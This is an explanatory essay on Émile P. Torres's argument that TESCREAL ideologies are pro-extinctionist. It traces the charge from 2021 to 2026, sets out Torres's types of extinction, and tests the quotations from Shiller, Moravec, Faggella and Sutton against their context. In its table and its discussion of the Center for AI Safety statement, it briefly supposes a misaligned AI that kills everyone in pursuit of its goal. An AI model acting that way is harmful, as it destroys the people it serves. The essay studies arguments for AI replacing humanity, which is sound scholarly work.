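# Émile P. Torres's argument that TESCREAL ideologies are pro-extinctionist

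## How the charge developed, from the 2021 Aeon essay to the present

Émile P. Torres (they/them) is a philosopher and historian who studies how people have thought about human extinction. Since 2021 Torres has attacked a family of ideas popular in the technology industry. By 2024 the attack had become a specific charge that adherents of these ideas are "pro-extinctionist", because they want Homo sapiens to give way to some superior kind of being, or at least wouldn't mind if it did. Torres accepts that many adherents would vehemently reject the label, since they say that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do. Torres replies that these adherents count our successors as "human" too, so by their definition Homo sapiens could die out without human extinction having happened.

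Torres used to hold these views. According to *Émile P. Torres* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist for the first decade of their career, and before 2017 they wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology and existential risk. In 2017 they published a book on existential risks that defended the general longtermist idea. (Effective altruism is the movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

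Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It is based on the ideas that future people matter, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that our actions can make their lives better or worse. Strong versions make the far future the top priority. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, but much of the groundwork came earlier, from Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing in a desirable way. That wording matters a lot for the later dispute because intelligent life that originates on Earth could include much besides Homo sapiens.

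Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biology. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* lists things transhumanists hope for, such as indefinitely long lives, new senses like echolocation, and mathematical ability to rival John von Neumann's. Someone who had changed enough in these ways would be "posthuman", a word Torres also uses for uploaded minds and for AIs that replace us.

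### The two essays of 2021

Torres's public break with longtermism came in two essays. The first, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, appeared in July 2021 and began with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. It already contained an early form of the later charge. Velcro City's *Longtermism is merely a more acceptable mask for transhumanism* reproduces a passage in which Torres says that what longtermists mean by "our potential" involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, "replacing humanity with a superior 'posthuman' species", colonising the universe, and creating a vast population of conscious beings.

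The better-known essay, *Against longtermism*, followed in Aeon in October. In it, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres first distinguishes longtermism from ordinary care for future generations. Torres says longtermists of Bostrom's kind think of humanity as if it were a single person with a potential to fulfil, and so conclude that nothing matters more ethically than fulfilling it. Torres thinks the analogy is bad and objects even more strongly to the conclusion.

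Torres warned that treating the permanent loss of our potential as the catastrophe that counts could lead people to neglect climate change, global poverty and animal suffering, which look small beside it. Torres quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres also warned of fanaticism. Bostrom had calculated that, given even a 1 per cent chance of 10^54 future people, cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth far more than a billion human lives. Torres asked readers to imagine political leaders who took that calculation seriously.

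Both dangers fall on living people. Torres argued, in short, that longtermism is dangerous because putting humanity's supposed potential above all else could make harm to actual people more likely, and later summed up the Aeon thesis with the phrase "harmful ideology". This is a serious accusation, but it differs from the charge of pro-extinctionism, because a person could neglect the poor for the sake of a distant future and still want Homo sapiens to be in it.

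### The first replies

Two researchers at Bostrom's institute replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. They discussed climate change, fanaticism and fair quotation, which suggests what readers took the charge to be at the time.

One critic complained that Torres had conflated longtermism with a particular brand of technological utopianism. MacAskill had offered several definitions of longtermism, all fairly close to plain concern for the long-run future. The critic wondered why Torres had gone to Bostrom instead of starting with these, and suspected that Torres wanted a narrower target. The same critic conceded that some early and well-known proponents had arguably over-emphasised the techno-utopian strand. The critic also conceded that the theory was unfinished, as Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had significantly changed the main statements in their paper on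 strong longtermism since 2019. If so, an objection to Bostrom's older papers may not apply to what longtermists now defend.

The other researcher accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk, but had left out the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Torres had also stopped just before the sentence in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both an existential catastrophe and a mere collapse of civilisation as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The critic also argued that "potential" sounds sinister only in the abstract, and that it refers to billions of people who would get to fall in love, listen to music and laugh at jokes.

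Torres reproduced this second reply in full and interleaved a rebuttal. They wrote that their target had always been the longtermism of Bostrom's work and of recent publications by Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, and that they were criticising the view Bostrom articulated, whether or not he held it. They added that they would even call themselves a longtermist of another sort. Torres also rejected the idea that these were only abstract exercises for philosophers, arguing that researchers on existential risk set out to change the world and that some of the most powerful people alive were listening. Torres also pointed out that the critic was defending an employer.

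The complaint about quotation has some merit, since Bostrom's next sentence changes how the "misstep" line reads. Torres's defence about the target seems right, because anyone may criticise a position without first settling whether the philosopher who set it out believes it. But that defence only covers a charge against a doctrine. Torres later began to say what named people want for our species, and those claims depend on whether the people actually hold the view.

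### From longtermism to TESCREAL, 2022 and 2023

In an August 2022 Salon essay, which Ethical Psychology (2022) excerpted, Torres next turned from the dangers of longtermism to the history of the community it came from. Torres wrote that the obvious place to start was Bostrom, whose papers of the early 2000s had "planted the seeds".

The acronym TESCREAL grouped these historically related movements into a single target of criticism. Torres coined it with computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in 2023 according to Jacobin (2025). The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass ours and transform the world abruptly, and cosmists want mind to spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the online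 community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve human reasoning and worries a lot about AI. In a Truthdig essay of June 2023, Torres traced both AI's boosters and the "doomers" who fear it to these ideologies.

Bundling the ideologies makes the later charge much easier to state, but also easier to apply too broadly. Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and admires rationalist writing about cognitive bias meets this definition even with no opinion on uploaded minds. Yet Torres describes what "TESCREALists" think about posthumans, and calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all. It probably does indicate shared origins and funders, but shared origins are weak evidence of what a given person wants now.

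Extinction became central to the charge in 2023. In April Torres wrote for Truthdig about the philosophical tradition of ending future suffering through nonexistence, where support for extinction would be expected. In "The ethics of human extinction", published by Aeon the same year, Torres observed that "'humanity' and 'extinction' can be defined in many different, equally legitimate ways". *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on what the word covers, takes up this sentence. In later essays, however, Torres treats one of these definitions as a trick.

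On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among others, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Twelve days later, in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) wrote in Salon that some notable signatories did not mean by "extinction" what most people mean. Torres distinguished between Homo sapiens disappearing, disappearing without successors, and disappearing but leaving the wrong successors, and argued that TESCREALists ultimately care only about the last two. If Homo sapiens died out and left suitable posthumans behind, Torres wrote, TESCREALists would see "a cause for rejoicing".

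The 2021 Aeon essay contains nearly everything that "pro-extinctionist" would later stand for, but not the word itself. Torres accuses adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies mainly of indifference to our species, and adds that they would welcome some scenarios in which we vanish. Torres returns repeatedly in later writings to the question of how far apart those two attitudes are.

Routledge published Torres's scholarly book, *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*, in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, so some references date it to 2024. It combines a history of Western thinking about extinction with a theory of its ethics. According to the AbeBooks description, Torres argues that extinction would be very bad under most circumstances, though the outcome might on balance be good. Torres also holds, according to the biography on Kris Yotam's wiki, that extinction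 without violence, such as through falling birth rates, would not be inherently bad. So Torres does not object to every future without Homo sapiens, though readers of the later, more combative essays might not guess this.

### The label reaches Silicon Valley

Most of the journalism that makes the charge under its present name came after the book. In *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, published in Truthdig in April 2024, Torres sorted people who favour extinction into three groups. The first two, philosophical pessimists and certain radical environmentalists, were familiar. The third was people in and around Silicon Valley who would be content to see machines replace us. Torres named Google's co-founder Larry Page, the AI researcher Richard Sutton and the "effective accelerationists", who want to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible. The article refers to "what I have been calling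 pro-extinctionism", so Torres had apparently used the term before.

Torres is more careful about transhumanists and longtermists in the same essay, describing them as "mostly indifferent" to the extinction of Homo sapiens, with some in favour. But Torres is less careful by the end. Elon Musk had presented himself as a humanist opposed to "extinctionists", and Torres replies that Musk is an extinctionist too, because Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims to merge human brains with AI. By that reasoning, anyone working on a technology that could eventually lead to posthumans is an extinctionist, whatever they hope will happen to everyone else.

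A year later, in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (Truthdig, April 2025), Torres drew a distinction the argument needed, between the descriptive claim that digital beings will replace us and the normative claim that they should. On Torres's reading, Sutton and Page make both claims. But Torres then identified "a pro-extinctionist stance that claims our species' days are numbered" as the heart of the worldview, and the claim that our days are numbered is a prediction that someone could make in despair. Torres also added Yudkowsky to the list, although Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligent AI in the near future, and called the ideologies an existential threat no less serious than thermonuclear war.

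The next essay responded to a bombing in May 2025, when a man whom the FBI described as driven by antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in California. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig that June, Torres compares the bomber's "efilist" creed, which seeks an end to all life, with the ideologies of Silicon Valley, and writes that adherents of the latter are "no less set on eliminating our species". Torres also allows that some of them are merely indifferent, and introduces the term "extinction neutralism" for that attitude. Torres credits the 2024 book with the typology of extinctions behind this comparison, and the essay adds a parallel division of pro-extinctionists into two camps. By this point Torres also counts accelerationism among the TESCREAL ideologies, though it has no letter in the acronym.

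In July, Torres (2025) published *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* in Tech Policy Press and made the argument's boldest claim about scale, that pro-extinctionism is "not a fringe ideology, but closer to the mainstream". Torres also now called the broad definition of "humanity" one of two "linguistic tricks", two years after telling Aeon's readers that many definitions were equally legitimate. The positions can be reconciled, since a definition may be legitimate in a philosophy paper and still mislead the public when a company uses it without explanation. But then the complaint is about disclosure, and it doesn't apply to people who state the definition openly.

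Torres's verdicts on individuals have also shifted. In the July essay, Torres counts Altman's interest in uploading minds among views that are "overtly pro-extinctionist". By September, Torres's answer to whether Altman's view is pro-extinctionist is "Kind of", based partly on a guess that Altman wouldn't object to digital posthumans taking over the world. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes this passage from Torres's newsletter. In the newsletter series, Torres also announced an entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, which would argue that almost all views within the movement fall somewhere between neutralism and pro-extinctionism.

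On 17 October 2025, Truthdig published Torres's attack on the new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The summary describes their warnings about superintelligent AI as cover for a "radical transhumanist agenda". By then Torres had extended the charge from people who welcome AI successors to those who campaign hardest against building them. Three days later, however, Torres (2025) used a narrow definition in *Call for Abstracts*, which invited philosophers to contribute to a special issue of the *International Journal of Ethical Leadership*. There, Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism is the normative view that AI or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species in the coming decades". The call names Page, Sutton and various effective accelerationists, but not longtermists.

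Even so, the invitation was not neutral. It asked what is morally wrong with advocating near-term extinction and how to counter the push for it effectively. It also mentioned that the investor Peter Thiel had hesitated when an interviewer asked whether humanity should persist, but omitted that he then said yes, which Torres had noted in July.

Other writers have since taken up the theme under other names. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* warned of "AI successionists" and called for a new humanism to stop them. Much like Torres's call for abstracts, the term refers to people who want the replacement to happen. It does not cover those who would merely accept it, who make up a large part of the movement Torres has been describing since 2023.

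## How Torres defines extinction, succession and pro-extinctionism

Torres's definition of "pro-extinctionist" determines whether the term covers people who would merely accept our replacement, and the most careful definitions are in Torres's academic papers. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an article in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three families. The framework comes from Torres's book and from a more general paper in *Synthese*, *On the extinction of humanity*. Torres calls the subject existential ethics, the study of whether our disappearance would be good or bad, right or wrong, and why.

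### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. Someone can dread the pain of dying without dreading nonexistence, or can dread both. There is little dispute about the process. On what Torres calls the consensus view, human extinction would be bad *at least* insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. People disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason.

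Equivalence theorists think there isn't, and would replace "at least" with "only". If a pandemic killed everyone, it would be the worst possible pandemic because it would have the highest possible death toll, but the absence of humans afterwards would add nothing to its badness. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died of old age, nothing bad would have happened. Torres's examples include the utilitarian Jan Narveson, who concludes that we have no obligation to perpetuate the species, and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who reaches a similar result from contractualism. (Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject.)

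Further-loss theorists think that Being Extinct is also bad, and often that it is much the worse part of extinction. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, illustrates this with Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second rules out everyone who might have lived later. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years, more than sixty thousand times today's population. Longtermists who count digital people living across the universe estimate that at least 10^58 people could exist. Other further-loss theorists worry less about numbers than about unfinished science,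 lost art, or the disappearance of the only beings that we know of that act for moral reasons.

Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. They need not think it would be good. Simon Knutsson, for example, holds that an empty world is the best possible one but wouldn't call it good. The view doesn't commit anyone to violence, and most pro-extinctionists reject killing. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, accepts extinction only if it comes about through people choosing not to have children. An exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which urges radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens.

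Torres illustrates the difference with a graph of badness against the number of deaths in a catastrophe. The line rises for nearly everyone as more people die. At the last death, it levels off for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists and drops for pro-extinctionists.

### What has to disappear

None of this settles what must vanish for humanity to count as extinct. Torres, in *Human Extinction*, gives a chapter to that question and distinguishes at least six types of extinction. The argument about Silicon Valley mainly uses three of them:

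- Terminal extinction happens if Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever.
- Final extinction happens if Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres uses "successor" to mean anything that comes after us. Succession can happen gradually, as people engineer their descendants into a new species, or through a separate line of machines. Even an AI that murdered everyone would be a successor. Normative extinction happens when our successors lack something they ought to have. People disagree about what that is, so whether it has happened depends on who is judging. A future of intelligent but unconscious machines would count as normative extinction for someone who thinks successors must be conscious, but not for someone who requires only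 intelligence.

Another type of extinction in the book is phyletic extinction. *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella, 2026), a Spanish essay on the book, describes it as the end of a particular species and contrasts it with the loss of whatever properties we think matter. Either could happen without the other: people might turn their minds into software and abandon biology, or Homo sapiens might survive but lose its "humanity", as in the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*. The film doesn't quite fit Torres's definition of normative extinction, which requires successors, but it is fair to ask why losing consciousness or reason should matter only when it happens to another species.

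Torres uses the difference between terminal and final extinction to divide pro-extinctionists into two kinds. Efilists want final extinction, as does the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group that asks people to stop having children. They want no successors because successors might suffer or keep damaging the natural world. The other kind wants terminal extinction without final extinction, so that posthumans inherit the world. In the June 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres argues that both are pro-extinctionist because neither wants a future that includes Homo sapiens.

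### How the definition of "humanity" does the work

The broad sense of "human", which lets many adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies say sincerely that they oppose human extinction, comes in more than one version. Bostrom defines humanity simply as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill, in their paper on strong longtermism, use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants with "at least comparable moral status", including non-biological ones. (A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake.) To these definitions Torres adds a minimal account of extinction, on which a type of thing is extinct if members of it existed at one time and none exist at some later time. With Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the argument runs as follows:

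1. Humanity consists of Homo sapiens and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not.
2. Humanity is extinct only if none of its members exist any longer.
3. Homo sapiens could disappear entirely and forever, yet leave descendants of that kind who go on existing.
4. Therefore, Homo sapiens could disappear entirely and forever without human extinction having happened.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is a stipulation, and premise 3 is plausible at least for engineered biological descendants, though more contentious for machines. But the conclusion is only about what certain people would *call* a future without our species, and leaves open whether they would welcome it.

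Bostrom defines humanity more loosely than Greaves and MacAskill do. Torres points out that an AI which killed everyone would itself be intelligent and from Earth, so by Bostrom's definition humanity would still exist. The killing could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if the AI ruined the prospects of intelligent life. To count as part of humanity under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the AI would need both moral status comparable to ours and a claim to be our descendant. Torres says that if it had both and killed eight billion people, this would still be a horrible catastrophe, but would resemble genocide more than the murder of everyone.

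The table applies the definitions to five cases in which Homo sapiens dies out. The last column gives the likely verdict of a longtermist who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's definition and cares mainly about how much value the future contains.

| Case | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Normative extinction? | Longtermist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No, as there are no successors | Human extinction. The deaths are terrible and the loss of the future is far worse. |
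| Everyone freely chooses childlessness | Yes | Yes | No, as there are no successors | Human extinction. Nobody dies early, but the whole future is still lost. |
| An engineered species outlives us | Yes | No | No, if it has what successors ought to have | Not human extinction. Acceptable, and perhaps very good, if the transition harms nobody. |
| An AI kills everyone to make paperclips | Yes | No | Yes | Human extinction, if the AI lacks moral status. About as bad as the asteroid. |
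| Conscious AIs succeed us | Yes | No | No, if their moral status is comparable to ours | Not human extinction, if they count as descendants. Perhaps very good, but terrible in one respect if they killed us. |

Terminal extinction happens in every row, so it can't explain why the longtermist's verdicts differ. The verdicts depend on the types of extinction in the next two columns and on how much harm people suffer along the way. This supports Torres's claim in the Salon essay that TESCREALists ultimately care only about those two types.

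An equivalence theorist would judge each case by how people died. The asteroid and the paperclip-making AI would be dreadful. Voluntary childlessness would be fine, and so would replacement by an engineered species if the last unmodified humans lived out their lives in peace. The longtermist and the equivalence theorist can therefore agree about peaceful succession, but they disagree sharply about universal voluntary childlessness, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

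The definition of "humanity" also matters less than Torres sometimes suggests. If longtermists agreed to use "human" only for Homo sapiens, they would have to describe the third row as human extinction, but they could still think it was no tragedy. They disagree with Torres about what is valuable, and changing the definition would only make that disagreement clearer.

### How one theory gets two labels

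According to a footnote in the Torres paper on superintelligence, some further-loss views should count as pro-extinctionist on a narrow definition of "humanity". One example is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing. If "humanity" includes posthumans, Being Extinct means that neither we nor they exist. All their wellbeing is lost, so the total utilitarian holds a further-loss view. If "humanity" means only Homo sapiens, Being Extinct is compatible with a galaxy full of happy posthumans. If those posthumans could also turn our share of energy and matter into more wellbeing than we can, the total would be higher without us, and the total utilitarian would have to say that Being Extinct is better than our continuing to exist.

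The second supposition is essential. Someone could think that a galaxy of posthumans would be wonderful and that it makes no difference whether a few billion Homo sapiens live alongside them. On Torres's graph, redrawn for a world that already has successors, this person's line would level off at the last human death instead of dropping. Because they don't value our disappearance, they are not pro-extinctionist by the paper's definition. Torres's other term, "extinction neutralism", describes them better.

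Some further-loss views would still count human extinction as a loss even if posthumans succeeded us. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen distinguishes philosophers who want to prevent extinction because there could be so many more flourishing lives from those who think humanity itself is valuable and should be conserved. Posthumans could live those flourishing lives. Perhaps they could also replace humanity as the thing worth conserving, if what one values about it is our capacity for language and moral reasoning. But someone who values this particular species, with its history, would regard its disappearance as a loss however good its successors were.

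### From "might wish" to "couldn't care less"

Torres applies the label cautiously in the Canadian paper. After showing that people can agree to avoid "human extinction" while meaning different things, Torres says in another footnote that "one might wish to classify versions of" transhumanism, longtermism and the other TESCREAL ideologies as pro-extinctionist. The phrase "versions of" allows that other versions don't qualify.

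A month later, Torres went further in another peer-reviewed article, published in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Torres first says that the goal of creating posthumanity "could be seen as" a form of pro-extinctionism, which the article defines as the view that our species should go extinct. Later, Torres writes that if "humanity" means our species, the views of leading transhumanists and longtermists "should be categorized as pro-extinctionist", since Homo sapiens would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. But this prediction doesn't show that their views fit the article's definition. A transhumanist could reject the prediction, or accept it and regret the outcome, without thinking that our species should go extinct.

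The magazine essays mostly omit these conditions. In the April 2024 Truthdig essay, Torres groups people who "aren't bothered by the possibility of human extinction" with people who hope to bring it about, and ascribes a "pro-extinctionist ideology" to the whole group. In the June 2025 essay, Torres says that TESCREALists "couldn't care less" about terminal extinction once posthumans have taken over. Two paragraphs later, Torres describes them as "pushing for a world in which our species is usurped and discarded", but someone who is indifferent to an outcome isn't pushing for it. Torres then says that some are merely indifferent, but only after accusing the whole movement of wanting humanity to go extinct.

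Torres's definitions support the version in the Canadian paper's footnote. The difference between scholarship and journalism does not fully explain why the versions differ, since all three 2025 pieces came out within about three months and the firmer of the two journal articles contains the weaker inference.

### Is the broad definition "sneaky"?

In the June 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres also accuses Silicon Valley's pro-extinctionists of exploiting the ambiguity of "human extinction" in a "sneaky and misleading way". Torres says most people who hear the phrase will think of the end of our species and agree without realising that the speaker means something else.

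This complaint is hard to sustain against the main books and papers. Greaves and MacAskill state how they will use "human". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he contrasts his definition with one based on the biological species and argues that the species concept may not track "what we have reason to value". She also quotes Ord's statement in *The Precipice* that his "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Torres also quotes published definitions of this kind.

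The wider field does not share a single hidden meaning of "extinction" either. The EA Forum's topic page *Human extinction* defines it as "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens", which is the narrow sense that Torres says most people have in mind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing AI from causing extinction, asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of them kept running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disappearance of the species and the destruction of humanity's potential as "different claims", and says that it counts biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would destroy that potential too.

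The charge has more force against short public statements. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning was 22 words long and defined no terms, and Torres says that at least 90 per cent of the organisation's funding comes from the TESCREAL community. But the warning was about AI causing extinction, and by Torres's own account the main worry was that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, which is the paperclip case in the table. If the AI lacks moral status, humanity has gone extinct under both the narrow definition and Greaves and MacAskill's. It has not gone extinct under Bostrom's definition, taken literally, because the AI would itself count as humanity. Homo sapiens dies out in this scenario whichever definition a signatory had in mind, so a reader who took the statement to mean that AI might wipe out our species was right about the danger, though they might have been wrong about why some of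 the signatories wanted to avoid it.

The ambiguity could cause real harm in debates about whether to build successors at all. As Torres notes, a person can sincerely say that we should avoid human extinction while working to create a species that will supplant us. Supporters who wanted to protect Homo sapiens would then be helping a project they would find repugnant. To show that a particular person had misled the public this way, though, Torres would need an example of that person relying on the broad meaning with reason to think the audience understood the narrow one.

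*‘Humanity’* also complicates the idea that the narrow definition is the ordinary one. Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings and tests it against three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* exists in all three, yet she suspects many people would say that humanity was over, or at least that what they valued in it had gone. She also mentions that scientists apply "human" to the whole genus *Homo*. An engineered species could perhaps be human in that sense after *Homo sapiens* had died out.

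So people can have honest reasons for defining "humanity" as more than one species. But Finneron-Burns doesn't accept Bostrom and Ord's conclusion that suitable machines would do just as well. She proposes defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On that definition, humanity ends if uploads or AIs replace us, even if they can do everything we can, and she considers that outcome no better than extinction.

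This gives Torres's unease about succession a philosophical defence that doesn't depend on anyone having been deceptive. But Finneron-Burns acknowledges that anyone who thinks human bodies matter in their own right has to explain why, since what we usually praise in humans is what they can do. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or machines write the symphonies, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

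## The passages Torres cites and what they say in context

Torres supports the charge mainly with short quotations from about a dozen people, including computer scientists, philosophers and company founders. In context, some of these people want AI to replace us, some expect it to do so whatever anyone wants, and some only want people to be able to change themselves.

A useful first step in sorting the quotations is Torres's distinction, in the April 2025 Truthdig essay, between the descriptive claim that digital beings will replace us and the normative claim that we should try to make this happen. Torres thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes the descriptive claim, because they assume nobody can stop technological progress, and attributes the normative claim to "many people" there.

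Some of Torres's evidence is only descriptive. Musk has written that humanity increasingly appears to be a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", comparing us to the small program that starts up a computer. But in an interview that Torres also quotes, Musk says biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop" in case AI turns out to be brittle, a reason to keep us around. Torres also cites Bostrom's conjecture that we will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom adds the condition that development efforts "do not effectively cease", so he allows that people could stop them.

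Someone who makes a normative claim may want our species to disappear or may only be willing to accept it. Several of the passages Torres cites support neither reading.

### Explicit arguments for replacement

The most developed argument for replacement that Torres cites comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. It runs roughly as follows:

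1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. We will find it comparatively easy to leave out human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. We should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if doing so changes who will exist.
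4. Artificial creatures could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same land, energy and materials.
5. Therefore, once we can create such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. To support the third, he starts from a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves, even if the people who suffered would not have existed without our choice. He sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying that we should make it better.

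Torres quotes Shiller's claim as a conditional but omits the limits Shiller puts on the proposal. Shiller rules out forcing the change on unwilling people, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Under his proposal, humanity would die out gradually as people had fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether we would have any obligation to do this. He also allows that we might keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, in which case terminal extinction would never happen.

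Torres could have quoted a more radical passage, a footnote in which Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures.

Shiller calls his argument "speculative" and says that readers may treat it as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion is a reason to reject one of its premises. But he defends the conclusion against three objections, and ends by saying that we need only "the grace to step out of the way". He seems to want our species gone if his premises are true. He values the better use of resources, though, and sees nothing good in our absence as such.

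The roboticist Hans Moravec is harder to classify. In *Human Culture*, Moravec (1989) wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity is living through its final century, and added that he would suggest ways to speed this up. This strongly supports Torres's argument, since Moravec predicts our replacement, approves of it and offers to help. Elsewhere he denied that it would be a loss. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that our "artificial progeny" would usurp the human race, but that what awaited us was "not oblivion". He told *Wired* in 1995, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, that robots would be "a continuation of us", and would not make us extinct any more than children make their parents' generation extinct.

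Moravec openly compares robots to children, but the comparison is weak because children belong to their parents' species and robots would not. He wants Homo sapiens to give way and denies that this would be extinction in any sense that matters. At least one critic objected before Torres did. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, has the subtitle "On the project to make human beings extinct" and opens with the passage from *Mind Children*.

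Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market-research company, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", which he defines as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the ruler of the world. He says creating one is ultimately the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats his remark that moral value will not always reside only in beings with "opposable thumbs".

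Faggella is making a normative claim, but his definition concerns who governs and leaves open whether humans go on living under the successor's rule. The passages show that he wants us to give up control and suggest that he would accept our disappearance. They don't show that he wants us to disappear, so Torres goes too far in calling him an "outright extinctionist". Not everyone who attends his events agrees with him, either. At an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, according to Vox, the former congressman Brad Carson exclaimed that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

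### Succession as something we should not resist

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Torres quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that AIs could "displace us from existence", and that we should "embrace and prepare for" succession. Torres is right that Sutton is both predicting succession and saying how we should respond to it. Sutton is less clear about what he thinks will happen to humans.

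Sutton gave a fuller account in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how the world should be run. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to "augmented humans", is inevitable.

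This argument is about power, and humans could lose power without dying out. Sutton also says that succession could turn out well or badly, and that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". Patel objected that we would worry about handing power even to future humans if they were going to be Nazis. This is a good objection, because if succession can go badly, its inevitability is a reason to try to influence it rather than to welcome it in any form.

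Sutton has often said he hopes people and AIs will coexist. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, in a 2023 talk, Sutton proposed treating some AIs more like citizens than tools and expected them to work peacefully with people whose goals differed from theirs. In September 2025, he called public fears that AI would cause human extinction exaggerated, according to *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (Wang, 2025). But in *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton still presented AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, which we should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

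One of Sutton's answers is much better evidence for Torres. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay whose author asked Sutton if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". If we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". That is hard to reconcile with his wish for voluntary change. Sutton would accept our disappearance, perhaps even a violent one, under some conditions, but he hasn't said that he wants it.

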